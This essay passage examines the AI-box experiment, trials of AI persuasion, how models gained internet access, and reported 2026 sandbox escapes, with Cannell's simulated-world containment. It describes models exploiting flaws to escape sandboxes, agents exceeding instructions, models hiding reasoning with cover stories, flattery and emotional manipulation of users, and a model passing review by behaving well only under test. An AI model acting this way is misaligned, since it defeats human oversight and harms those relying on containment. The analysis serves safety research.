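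A critic told Datawitch that you can't learn from the game how a guard would treat a real and possibly hostile superintelligence. Datawitch agreed that the stakes are lower but said the AI player's task is also much harder, and that any wins even so are "at least weak evidence" for what a superintelligence could do.

This reply is fair about ability, but it doesn't address the advantages the rules give the AI player. A win that depends on the gatekeeper being unable to look away or consult anyone else may not carry over to a real laboratory, however clever the AI is.

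pinkgothic's logs allow a small test of Yudkowsky's reason for secrecy. As he had predicted, one of the first commenters said that they would never have given in. But the same commenter found the log very convincing about what *someone* would do with a boxed AI that seemed sentient. Another, who still found the result hard to believe, accepted that this game at least was real. Publication therefore won over people whom a secret transcript would probably have left unmoved. The drawback is that players behave differently if they expect an audience. Datawitch had said things in the game that were not for LessWrong to read, and a gatekeeper who knows the log will be public has an extra reason not to look gullible.

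### Variants closer to a real box

In 2002 Anders Sandberg suggested to Yudkowsky that a committee of gatekeepers could sit in one room, with an audience, while the AI spoke to them over a computer link. Whether a committee is safer than one guard depends on how it decides. Suppose three guards each have an independent 30% chance of giving in. If any one of them can open the box, the AI gets out 66% of the time. If two have to agree, it gets out 22% of the time, and if all three do, about 3%. In practice the guards would influence one another, and the AI could try to set them against each other.

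Contributors to *The AI Box Experiment* proposed giving control of the outside connections to people who have little or no contact with the AI. One person could also ask the questions while another received the answers. The AI would then have to work through an intermediary to persuade someone it can't talk to.

The effect of giving the gatekeeper time to consult is just as easy to test. The gatekeeper could take a day to decide and show the conversation to colleagues who had not taken part in it. pinkgothic thought Tarwedge would make a great gatekeeper in real life, where he could "step away, breathe, and consult with other people". SoundLogic's second thoughts suggest that a delay would prevent at least some releases.

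Yudkowsky proposed a version in which the gatekeeper can destroy the AI at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED" and has told friends beforehand that they will do so immediately. The AI player gets one sentence before that. Yudkowsky had not played this version, but he thought that for a huge stake he would have a decent chance against someone who believed in boxing. Readers noted that curiosity might keep the gatekeeper listening, but that nothing in the game rewards it. One suggested a contest in which gatekeepers score points for everything they get out of the AI before destroying it, and lose if they release it. This is closer to the position of a real laboratory, which wants the AI's answers and has to decide when to stop asking.

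### A trial that could measure the rate

A contributor to the *Eclipse Phase* thread wanted someone to run the experiment properly and publish it with transcripts. This would take many more games and a fixed plan, but no new technology.

Researchers would recruit gatekeepers from the general public without mentioning AI boxing in the advertisement. Each would read the same short backstory and then explain in writing why releasing the AI could be a disaster. Those who couldn't explain this, or didn't intend to refuse to release the AI, would not take part. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* asks who should talk to a boxed AI while keeping the power to destroy it. A second group of specially selected gatekeepers would help answer that question, since a laboratory would choose its gatekeepers more carefully.

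The gatekeepers also need a reason to listen and a reason to be careful. Suppose that each starts with $200, and that a coin toss decides in secret whether the AI is safe. Releasing a safe AI earns $20 more, and releasing an unsafe one loses the $200. If the gatekeeper thinks the AI is safe with probability *p*, release pays only when

20*p* > 200(1 − *p*), so *p* > 10/11, or about 91%.

Someone playing an unsafe AI can say anything that someone playing a safe one can, so conversation alone should rarely make a gatekeeper confident enough to open the box. Some gatekeepers will open it anyway, out of boredom or to see what happens. A control group would therefore talk for just as long to an AI player who never asks for release. The difference between the two groups' release rates would measure the effect of persuasion. Repeating some games with a tenth of the money would show how much the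 stakes matter.

At least ten people should take turns as the AI, so that one gifted persuader can't decide the result. If gatekeepers release the AI in 10% of 400 games, the margin of error is about three percentage points, or somewhat more if the AI players differ greatly in skill. If no gatekeeper releases it in 300 games, the true rate is probably below 1%. To find out whether a day's delay cuts releases from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 games with the delay and 200 without. They would register the plan in advance and report every game.

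At two and a half hours each, 400 games would take 1,000 hours of conversation, which a funded laboratory could manage. Ethical approval would be harder to get. Participants would have to be free to leave at any time, and a review board would surely forbid the methods that disgusted Tuxedage, so the trial would probably underestimate what an unscrupulous persuader could do.

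## Controlled experiments on how well AI models persuade people

The AI-box games had no comparison group. In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants by chance to talk to a persuasive AI or have a neutral conversation, so any later difference between the groups can be attributed to the persuasion. Tens of thousands of people have taken part in such trials, giving their opinions on politics, answering quiz questions or deciding what to do with small sums of money. None had to decide whether to release an AI, so applying the results to a gatekeeper takes some care.

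### AI models against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, or at the University of Oxford.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that was trying to raise their rating. The researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Everyone then rated the policy again. The effect of the persuasion is the difference between the groups' average final ratings.

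An average effect of ten points could mean that everybody moved from 40 to 50, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 and the other nine didn't move. The second possibility is much worse when people are guarding a box, because one guard in ten would be completely converted.

The human persuaders included 132 ordinary crowd workers, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations on doorsteps and streets for various causes. The best persuader in each group except the ordinary crowd workers won £1,000, which gave the skilled groups a reason to try hard.

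| Persuader | Average effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, reread their old conversations and see what it would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was small enough to be due to chance.

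Participants who initially opposed the policy were also more likely to support it after talking to an AI (48%) than after talking to a human (24% to 34%, depending on the group). These percentages are not adjusted for people whose answers would have changed anyway.

Yudkowsky's side argues that if a human can persuade a gatekeeper, a superintelligence could too. These results support that inference, since AI models well short of superintelligence already change people's opinions more than expert humans do. The results are also relevant to whether Yudkowsky won his games through a rare talent. Persuaders within the same group hardly differed, with an estimated standard deviation of only 0.7 points, and the highest estimate for a single human was 9.9. Outstanding persuaders therefore seem to be rare or non-existent in this kind of conversation, though persuading a gatekeeper may require a different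 skill.

### Why the AI models won

The AI models won mainly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI made around 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

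Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

Vinge's prisoner used his speed to think about what to say, while the AI models used theirs to say more. There is no evidence in these experiments that the models found words a human could not have foreseen, which is what Yudkowsky's argument requires of a superintelligence. A laboratory terminal that passed only fifty words every minute and a half would remove most of the advantage that present models have. But it would also make the AI less useful, and even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as coached champions.

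### Model size, training and accuracy

The researchers chose the fact-heavy approach because of an earlier, much larger study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 British political issues with 76,977 UK adults, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with about the same size but different later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a small open model at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger commercial model.

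If the trend for size continued in a straight line, raising the effect from 10 points to 50 would take 25 tenfold increases in computing power, which is impossible in practice. This is some evidence that persuasive power doesn't grow explosively with a model's size. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because size is a poor measure of ability and nobody knows whether the trend holds so far beyond the models tested.

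Giving a model the participant's opinion and reasons, or training it on such details along with age, gender and politics, increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked better, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Knowing the listener thus mattered surprisingly little in nine-minute conversations about political issues, whereas arguments about boxing usually assume that the AI must first understand its guard. However, a boxed AI might learn much more about a guard over months of conversation than a questionnaire contains.

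The models were least accurate under the settings that made them most persuasive. Fact-checkers, mostly automated, rated only 62% of claims by one version of GPT-4o as accurate when it was told to supply as many facts as it could, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying didn't seem to explain the persuasiveness, because a model that the researchers told to make up information was no more persuasive. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have a maximum effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

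A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect on their opinions remained. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed participants again after five to ten months. The AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to no detectable effect. Giving guards a month to reconsider might therefore undo much of the persuasion, but neither study measured how much remained the next day.

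### Paid quiz-takers who took bad advice

Most people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, but *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with money at stake. Americans took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Everyone received £5, and the most accurate received another £10. Some took the quiz alone. The rest had to discuss each question for at least two minutes with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who could earn a bonus for being persuasive. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz-takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

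When Claude argued for the wrong answer, the quiz-takers chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% when a human did. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so persuasion explains only part of those figures. Claude's false arguments reduced accuracy from 70% to 55%, or about one extra mistake for every seven questions. The human persuaders caused about half as many extra mistakes.

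One quiz-taker wasn't sure whether Charles Darwin had sailed on the *Beagle*. Claude replied that Darwin sailed on the *Endeavour* and Captain Cook on the *Beagle*, which is backwards, and added that it remembered this from a history of science class.

This is the closest parallel in these trials to a gatekeeper who loses money by giving in, but the stakes were tiny. Fifty bonuses of £10 among 708 quiz-takers average 71 pence per person, or seven pence a question. The partner was also right half the time, so quiz-takers could lose money by ignoring good advice, whereas a gatekeeper can safely say no without knowing anything.

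Some people went along with Claude on only one question in ten, and others on all ten. A laboratory could choose its guards from the first group, and they might keep a dangerous AI in the box. But someone who rejects nine suggestions out of ten is probably rejecting plenty of good ones, and so would get little use out of a safe AI.

### Signing, giving and keeping

Releasing an AI is an action, and people often don't act on their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, invited UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also raised the average donation to the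 organisation behind the petition by eight pence.

The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to win agreement, but it was the least effective of the eight approaches in the second experiment at getting them to sign. The most effective was a mixture that also used emotion, appeals to the person's identity, small commitments that led to larger ones, and the prospect of regret. Effects on opinion in other trials are therefore a poor guide to how often a gatekeeper would act.

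The extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause, while the changes of opinion came mostly from people who did not. A gatekeeper who thinks release would be a disaster resembles the people who did not sympathise, whose opinions changed more than their behaviour. A gatekeeper who already feels sorry for the AI is more likely to let it out. This fits the AI-box games in which gatekeepers gave in to compassion.

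AI models have also persuaded people to donate real money. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Human canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the earlier conversations with canvassers nor those with Claude had a detectable effect on what they gave.

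In a trial with more money at stake, an AI that wasn't told to persuade anyone made no measurable difference to how much people gave to charity. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity if they won it. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, others with another participant, and the rest with nobody. People found the AI's advice much more convincing than a human's. But they chose to give £26 on average after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 after talking to nobody, differences small enough to be chance. People may therefore call an adviser convincing without acting any differently. The AI suggested an amount in 64% of its conversations, but the researchers had told it only that someone would ask for advice and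 that it should stay on topic. The trial therefore didn't test how well people resist an AI instructed to persuade them.

### People who know what the AI wants

A gatekeeper knows from the start that the boxed AI wants to get out, while participants in most persuasion trials know much less about their partner's aims. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested how much such knowledge helps people resist persuasion in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Some of the 3,208 Americans in the study read a short warning before talking with an AI that would try to change their political views. The warning said that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

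Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them cut the change in their views by about half. In one of the two experiments, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this did not significantly reduce the change any further.

A laboratory could give its guards a much stronger defence than a few sentences on a screen, such as weeks of training with examples of manipulation. Still, half of the effect remained, and some gatekeepers in the AI-box games released the AI even though they knew exactly what the AI player wanted.

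### From a changed opinion to an open box

A gatekeeper also starts from a much firmer position than these participants, who had filled in a form a few minutes earlier and could change their answers without anyone reminding them of what they had said before. None of the trials included anything like the public conversation that Hal Finney proposed for the AI-box games, so participants could change their minds without going back on their word. Disagreement alone offered little protection. In the 2025 experiments, participants who disagreed at first moved by 15 points on average, compared with 9 for all participants, though they also had more room to move.

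The conversations were also short. Even in the longest trials, they typically lasted 14 minutes, while in every AI-box game of known length that ended in release, the gatekeeper had been talking for more than two hours. Multiplying the 14-minute effect by nine would not give a reliable estimate for two hours. The effect may grow more slowly than that, because the best arguments may come early and people may become suspicious, or faster, because people may grow tired or fond of the AI. The trials don't show which matters more.

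The average effect in a persuasion experiment is the hardest result to apply to the AI-box scenario, because it doesn't show how many people would change their minds enough to open the box. Suppose a gatekeeper's willingness to open it starts at 5 on a scale of 100, release requires 90, and a conversation raises willingness by 13 points on average. The typical gatekeeper ends at 18 and still refuses. How many reach 90 depends on how widely the effect varies from person to person. If it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, about one gatekeeper in 6,000 opens the box. With a standard deviation of 30 points, about one in 120 does, which is roughly fifty times as many for the same average effect.

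Election researchers can reasonably focus on average effects, because many small shifts can decide a close vote. For an AI box, the few people who respond most strongly matter more than everyone else combined. Trials would be more useful for judging boxes if researchers also reported how many participants went from firm refusal to full agreement, and compared that number with the control group's.

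### One guard or a hundred

Even a small chance of release adds up over many conversations. If each one ends in release with probability *p*, and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one release in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100 this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance of release per conversation | In 10 conversations | In 100 | In 1,000 |
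|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the risk over 100 conversations to 1%, a laboratory would need guards who give in only about once in 10,000 conversations. Showing that they are this reliable would take about 30,000 test conversations without a release. The four experiments with debaters and canvassers included fewer than 19,000 conversations in total.

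However, conversations with the same guard are not independent, which can help the laboratory. Suppose that one guard in ten has a 10% chance of giving in each time and the other nine never give in, so the average is again 1%. The chance of a release is still 63% if the AI talks to 100 different guards once each, but only 10% if it talks to one guard 100 times, because the laboratory has probably picked one who never gives in. Rehearsals would reduce it further by exposing susceptible guards, who each have only a 4% chance of getting through 30 realistic rehearsals without giving in.

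A guard may also become harder to persuade with practice. In the quiz trial, Liu and colleagues found that Claude's success rate fell by about one percentage point with each question, while the human persuaders' rate stayed the same. The fall was steepest after a quiz-taker had rejected a false argument. People who had remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one agreed with Claude 60% of the time afterwards, compared with 73% before.

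But people need to find out when an adviser has been wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions in turn with the same AI assistant. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants learned to rely on an always-correct assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one only 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded people 48% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most often associated with success. People who enjoy thinking hard were the best at resisting, which is some evidence against the suspicion that LessWrong members lose AI-box games because they take arguments too seriously.

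People can check whether a boxed AI's proof is valid or its drug works, but they can't check before releasing it whether it would behave well once free. An AI that wanted to get out could therefore give correct answers while people were checking them, then use the trust it had earned. Jones and colleagues tested a similar strategy on a small scale. In one experiment, 24 participants had four conversations with an assistant that argued for the correct answer each time, and saw afterwards that it had been right. In the fifth conversation it argued for a false answer, and their confidence moved towards that answer by 46 points on average. Participants had been unsure about the last question from the start, which made the assistant's task easier, but a gatekeeper would also be unsure what a boxed AI would do once free.

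## How real AI systems came to have network access

In Yudkowsky's argument, a guard decides whether to release an AI, and the AI uses their conversation to influence the decision. Companies connected language models to the internet for commercial reasons, without a model needing to persuade anyone to grant it access.

### From web search to agents

In 2021, OpenAI's researchers gave a language model called WebGPT live access to the web. It answered questions by sending searches to Bing and following links. In their paper, the researchers noted that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reference for its own answer. They judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low, because it couldn't fill in forms and was far from capable enough to get around that restriction.

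ChatGPT had no web access when OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022. Millions of people were soon talking to it, so it wasn't strictly in a box, but its training data ended in 2021 and it could learn of later events only from what they typed. In February 2023 Microsoft introduced a Bing chatbot that could search the web and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. On 23 March OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services, and a web browser of its own. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023) noted that this put ChatGPT on a par with Bing.

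According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT launched. *New ChatGPT Plugins Link Present-Day Internet and Third-Party Apps to Generative AI* (2023) quotes the company calling plugins "eyes and ears" for language models because they provide information too recent or too personal to be in the training data. OpenAI introduced them gradually, partly for safety, so that it could study how people used them and what problems arose. It therefore expected to learn whether the system was safe partly by connecting it, whereas supporters of boxing had wanted to find out before they connected an AI to anything.

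The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, which OpenAI said would reduce some risks without eliminating them. Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2002 that an AI can send messages out even over a connection like this. The restriction applied only to the browser, and other plugins could order groceries through Instacart or work with Gmail and Google Sheets through Zapier.

Some users went further on their own. A week after the announcement, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that let GPT-4 pursue a goal by planning its own steps and searching the web. In April an anonymous user told a copy to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but nothing came of the attempt. A laboratory can try to choose guards who resist persuasion, but once it sells access to a model, customers like this one can connect the model to the internet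 without the model having to persuade them.

Agents that act online became ordinary products in 2025. In January, OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser by clicking, typing and filling in forms, and handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. In July, OpenAI added similar abilities to ChatGPT. Such products are of little use without network access, which they need for tasks like booking a table through a restaurant's website.

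The humans in "That Alien Message" spend 3.5 million years learning the aliens' psychology and persuading them to grant network access. ChatGPT's developers gave it network access less than four months after its release, without needing to be persuaded. But they didn't think it was very dangerous, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how people would guard an AI they feared. It does fit a 2008 prediction by one of the story's readers that people won't take elaborate precautions until someone has proved them necessary.

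### What Yudkowsky said about it

In 2002, Yudkowsky was arguing about whether an AI could reach the internet at all. By March 2023, he could assume that it started there. His TIME article that month describes an AI "initially confined to the internet" that gets out into the physical world by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. In interviews that year, he contrasted the old debate about sealed AIs with companies that weren't even trying to seal theirs.

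He still used the story's situation to explain the danger. On Lex Fridman's podcast the same month, he asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer owned by aliens who thought very slowly. They discussed escaping through flaws in the aliens' software and by influencing the aliens themselves.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also treats network access as something companies already provide. The book presents what an AI could do with that access as the harder question. One of its examples is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X (formerly Twitter). In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, which suggests that an AI with an audience can raise money without deceiving anyone. However, Truth Terminal's human creator looked after the account, so the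 chatbot wasn't acting alone.

This makes Yudkowsky's case for danger simpler, because he no longer has to show that a guard would give in. But it isn't evidence for his original claim that a superintelligence could talk its way past someone determined to refuse, since companies connect their models to make money.

### People who took a model's side

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began talking to its language model LaMDA in autumn 2021 to test it for hateful or discriminatory language. He came to believe that it was sentient. In one conversation, it wrote that it had a very deep fear of being turned off and that this would be exactly like death. Lemoine took his concerns to Google's executives and invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, which he said had asked for one. Google put him on leave in June 2022. He then published the conversation, and Google dismissed him in July.

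Lemoine's job was to look for faults in the model, so he was the sort of person a laboratory might choose as a gatekeeper. He broke his employer's rules on the model's behalf and lost his job. His case supports the idea that a guard can come to sympathise with an AI strongly enough to act, as some gatekeepers in the AI-box games did.

The LaMDA episode is much weaker evidence that an AI can bring this about on purpose. LaMDA's answers depended heavily on the questions. Early in the published conversation, Lemoine told it he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. When a Washington Post reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Nobody has shown that LaMDA had a plan, and Lemoine may have done much of the persuading himself. He also publicised the model without releasing it.

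Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reacted as Lemoine did. If the true rate were one person in 300, a laboratory with 100 guards would have about a 28% chance of employing at least one person who would react that way. In March 2023, nine months after Lemoine went public, Google offered Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, to everyone in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA.

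Microsoft's Bing chatbot came closer to deliberate persuasion in February 2023, when it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, which he did not do. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited conversations to five exchanges. Such a limit would also be a good defence against the slow persuasion of the AI-box games. But users wanted longer conversations, and Microsoft soon began to relax the limit.

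Far more people took the side of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many users found warm and encouraging. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within about a day OpenAI promised to bring it back for paying customers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still several hundred thousand people. Users campaigned again, but OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

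The first of these campaigns resembles the milder argument from the SL4 list, in which an AI pleases people until they demand more access to it than its guards want to give. The model did not need a plan to win loyal supporters, because developers train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer. OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

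However, these users wanted to keep a product they already had. OpenAI could give it back without expecting a catastrophe, but in 2026 it refused. The campaigns therefore don't show what a company would do if its customers demanded a model that its staff thought too dangerous to release.

In a 2026 evaluation, a Claude model tried to persuade people outside the test. That attempt is more relevant to Yudkowsky's claim than anything LaMDA or GPT-4o did, but the controlled trials measured much smaller changes of mind than would be needed to persuade a determined guard.

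### OpenAI disconnects its strongest models

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models used a software flaw to break out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and reach the public internet. They attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026) explains that the models had been running without OpenAI's usual safeguards because the company was counting on the sandbox to confine them. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

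Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US congressman Ted Lieu's website, attributes this to a configuration error by an outside company testing the model.

In September an OpenAI research model exploited another misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and connected to another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. (A Reuters report, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to 2 September, but other reports give the 20th.)

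OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that, in one case, the agents posted already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. These agents already had network access, so it was too late to confine them to a box. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

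None of the reports on the 2026 escapes mentions a guard who agreed to let a model out.

| Case | How the model reached the internet | Who decided to allow it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | OpenAI built the connection for its users | OpenAI |
| OpenAI models, summer 2026 | They exploited a software flaw | nobody |
| Meta model, disclosed August 2026 | A testing company made a configuration error | nobody |
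| OpenAI research model, September 2026 | It exploited a misconfiguration | nobody |

Better boxes would have helped a great deal in these cases, although Yudkowsky had argued that spending money on the box doesn't help because the AI can persuade the guard. But better boxes are difficult to build. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI closed some of the connections between its training systems and the internet, but kept others for monitoring, record-keeping and checking identities. It then had AI agents look for weaknesses, and they found some limited way to reach the internet through almost all of these services, according to 凤凰网. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

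OpenAI has fixed flaws, tightened its network restrictions and stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. It intends to keep this ban until it judges its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Vinge's prisoner, who thinks much faster than people do, would experience those 35 seconds as more than a year.

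The isolation applies mainly to research. OpenAI requires one review before its staff can use a new model and another before public release. Between the two reviews, staff work with the model under close monitoring, so it can send answers to many people long before its release.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources describe models that are hard to control in internal tests and that sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for it. Some staff want to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. Because the sources are anonymous, it is hard to judge from outside how severe the problem is, but neither company disputed their account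 of it when replying. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Keeping a model internal while publishing its work would be close to what supporters of boxing proposed in 2002, and it already happens to some extent. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. A business plan or a drug design is much harder to check.

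### Whether persuasion is still the weak point

One could reasonably conclude from this history that Yudkowsky's argument is out of date. The leading companies connected their models to the internet instead of boxing them. When models later escaped from sandboxes, they did so through technical flaws, so even a gatekeeper with perfect willpower would not have stopped any of them.

But OpenAI's strongest models are now back in a box during training, and people have to decide when to let them out. Passing a safety review is a modern version of convincing the gatekeeper that an AI is Friendly. A model could pass without pleading, by behaving well whenever it recognised a test. The reviewers would then release it knowingly and voluntarily, as Yudkowsky's rules required. One researcher told Mills that if companies make models smarter than people, the models will "be able to trick us successfully".

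I find this more convincing as a worry about future models than as an account of what has gone wrong so far. Until developers can build a box without technical flaws, a model trying to get out has little reason to persuade anyone. As boxes improve, people's decisions about whether to release a model will matter more.

That decision will also differ from the one in the AI-box games. Reviewers at a company have more time than a lone gatekeeper, colleagues to consult, and test results to rely on instead of a conversation. But a gatekeeper in most of the games had little to gain by opening the box, while a company can earn billions of dollars by releasing a better model than its rivals'. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. If they are right, a model might only have to give executives an excuse to release it.

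## Simulated worlds whose inhabitants are never contacted

In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI, proposed raising communities of AIs in a consistent simulated world and having them believe they are its natural inhabitants. Unlike models under review at a company, which can know that people are examining them, these AIs would have no idea there was anyone to persuade. They wouldn't try to escape, because they would have no reason to think they were in a box. Cannell compared the idea to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his home town is a television set.

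### How the sandbox works

Cannell wanted to model the AIs loosely on the human brain and raise them in a society, so that they would think like humans and reasonably believe they were human. The simulation's operators would have almost unlimited power over it, and could pause the world, rewind it, and listen to a spoken version of any AI's inner monologue.

He thought a few operators could supervise a great many AIs, much as a few guards control a large prison. Simple software would turn the AIs' thoughts into text, and the operators would search it as people search the web. If 1,000 AIs each thought at 150 words a minute in a world running 100 times faster than real time, they would produce 15 million words a minute, and it would take 60,000 people reading 250 words a minute to keep up. The operators would therefore depend on the search to find dangerous thoughts, however the AIs phrased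 them.

Cannell called such a world a "Mind Prison" for minds up to a certain level of intelligence if those minds are "incredibly unlikely to formulate correct world-beliefs" about the outside world and the humans watching them. He considered such beliefs necessary for escape. By this definition, a world that confines a mind of human ability might not confine a more intelligent one.

To keep the inhabitants ignorant, the builders must put information into the world only when they construct it, and afterward only let information out.

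### Why the story's plot would fail

Some readers treated the proposal as one more attempt to box an AI. Cannell replied that it differed from *That Alien Message*, whose plot depends on a "large and obvious grand reveal". In the story, the people of Earth have no evidence of anyone outside their universe until the aliens make the stars flicker.

If the aliens had never contacted humanity, humans would have had no grids to study, no lesson about the word "rock", no way to learn how to reply, and nobody to persuade. They would still have thought sixty billion times faster than the aliens, but they would have spent the half billion years on their own affairs. Some would probably have wondered whether they lived in a simulation, as some people do now, but they could not have learned that the simulators had tentacles.

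| | "That Alien Message" | AI-box experiment | Cannell's sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mind know of outsiders? | not until the grids arrive | yes, from the start | no |
| Do outsiders send it messages? | yes | yes | no |
| Can it answer? | yes, after about a million years of lessons | yes | no |
| Who can release it? | the aliens, who don't realise what they are allowing | the gatekeeper, knowingly | the operators, on their own initiative |
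| What good does it do the outsiders? | Yudkowsky doesn't say | answers, such as a cure for cancer (imaginary in the games) | inventions and research that operators copy out |

The sandbox also differs greatly from Colin Hales's bottle, whose prisoner had never met any people. Cannell's AIs would grow up among humanlike minds and learn a great deal about what motivates them. They would lack only the knowledge that such minds also existed outside and a way to reach them. If an operator's mistake provided both, the AIs would already be well prepared to persuade someone.

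### Gods, dreams and promotions

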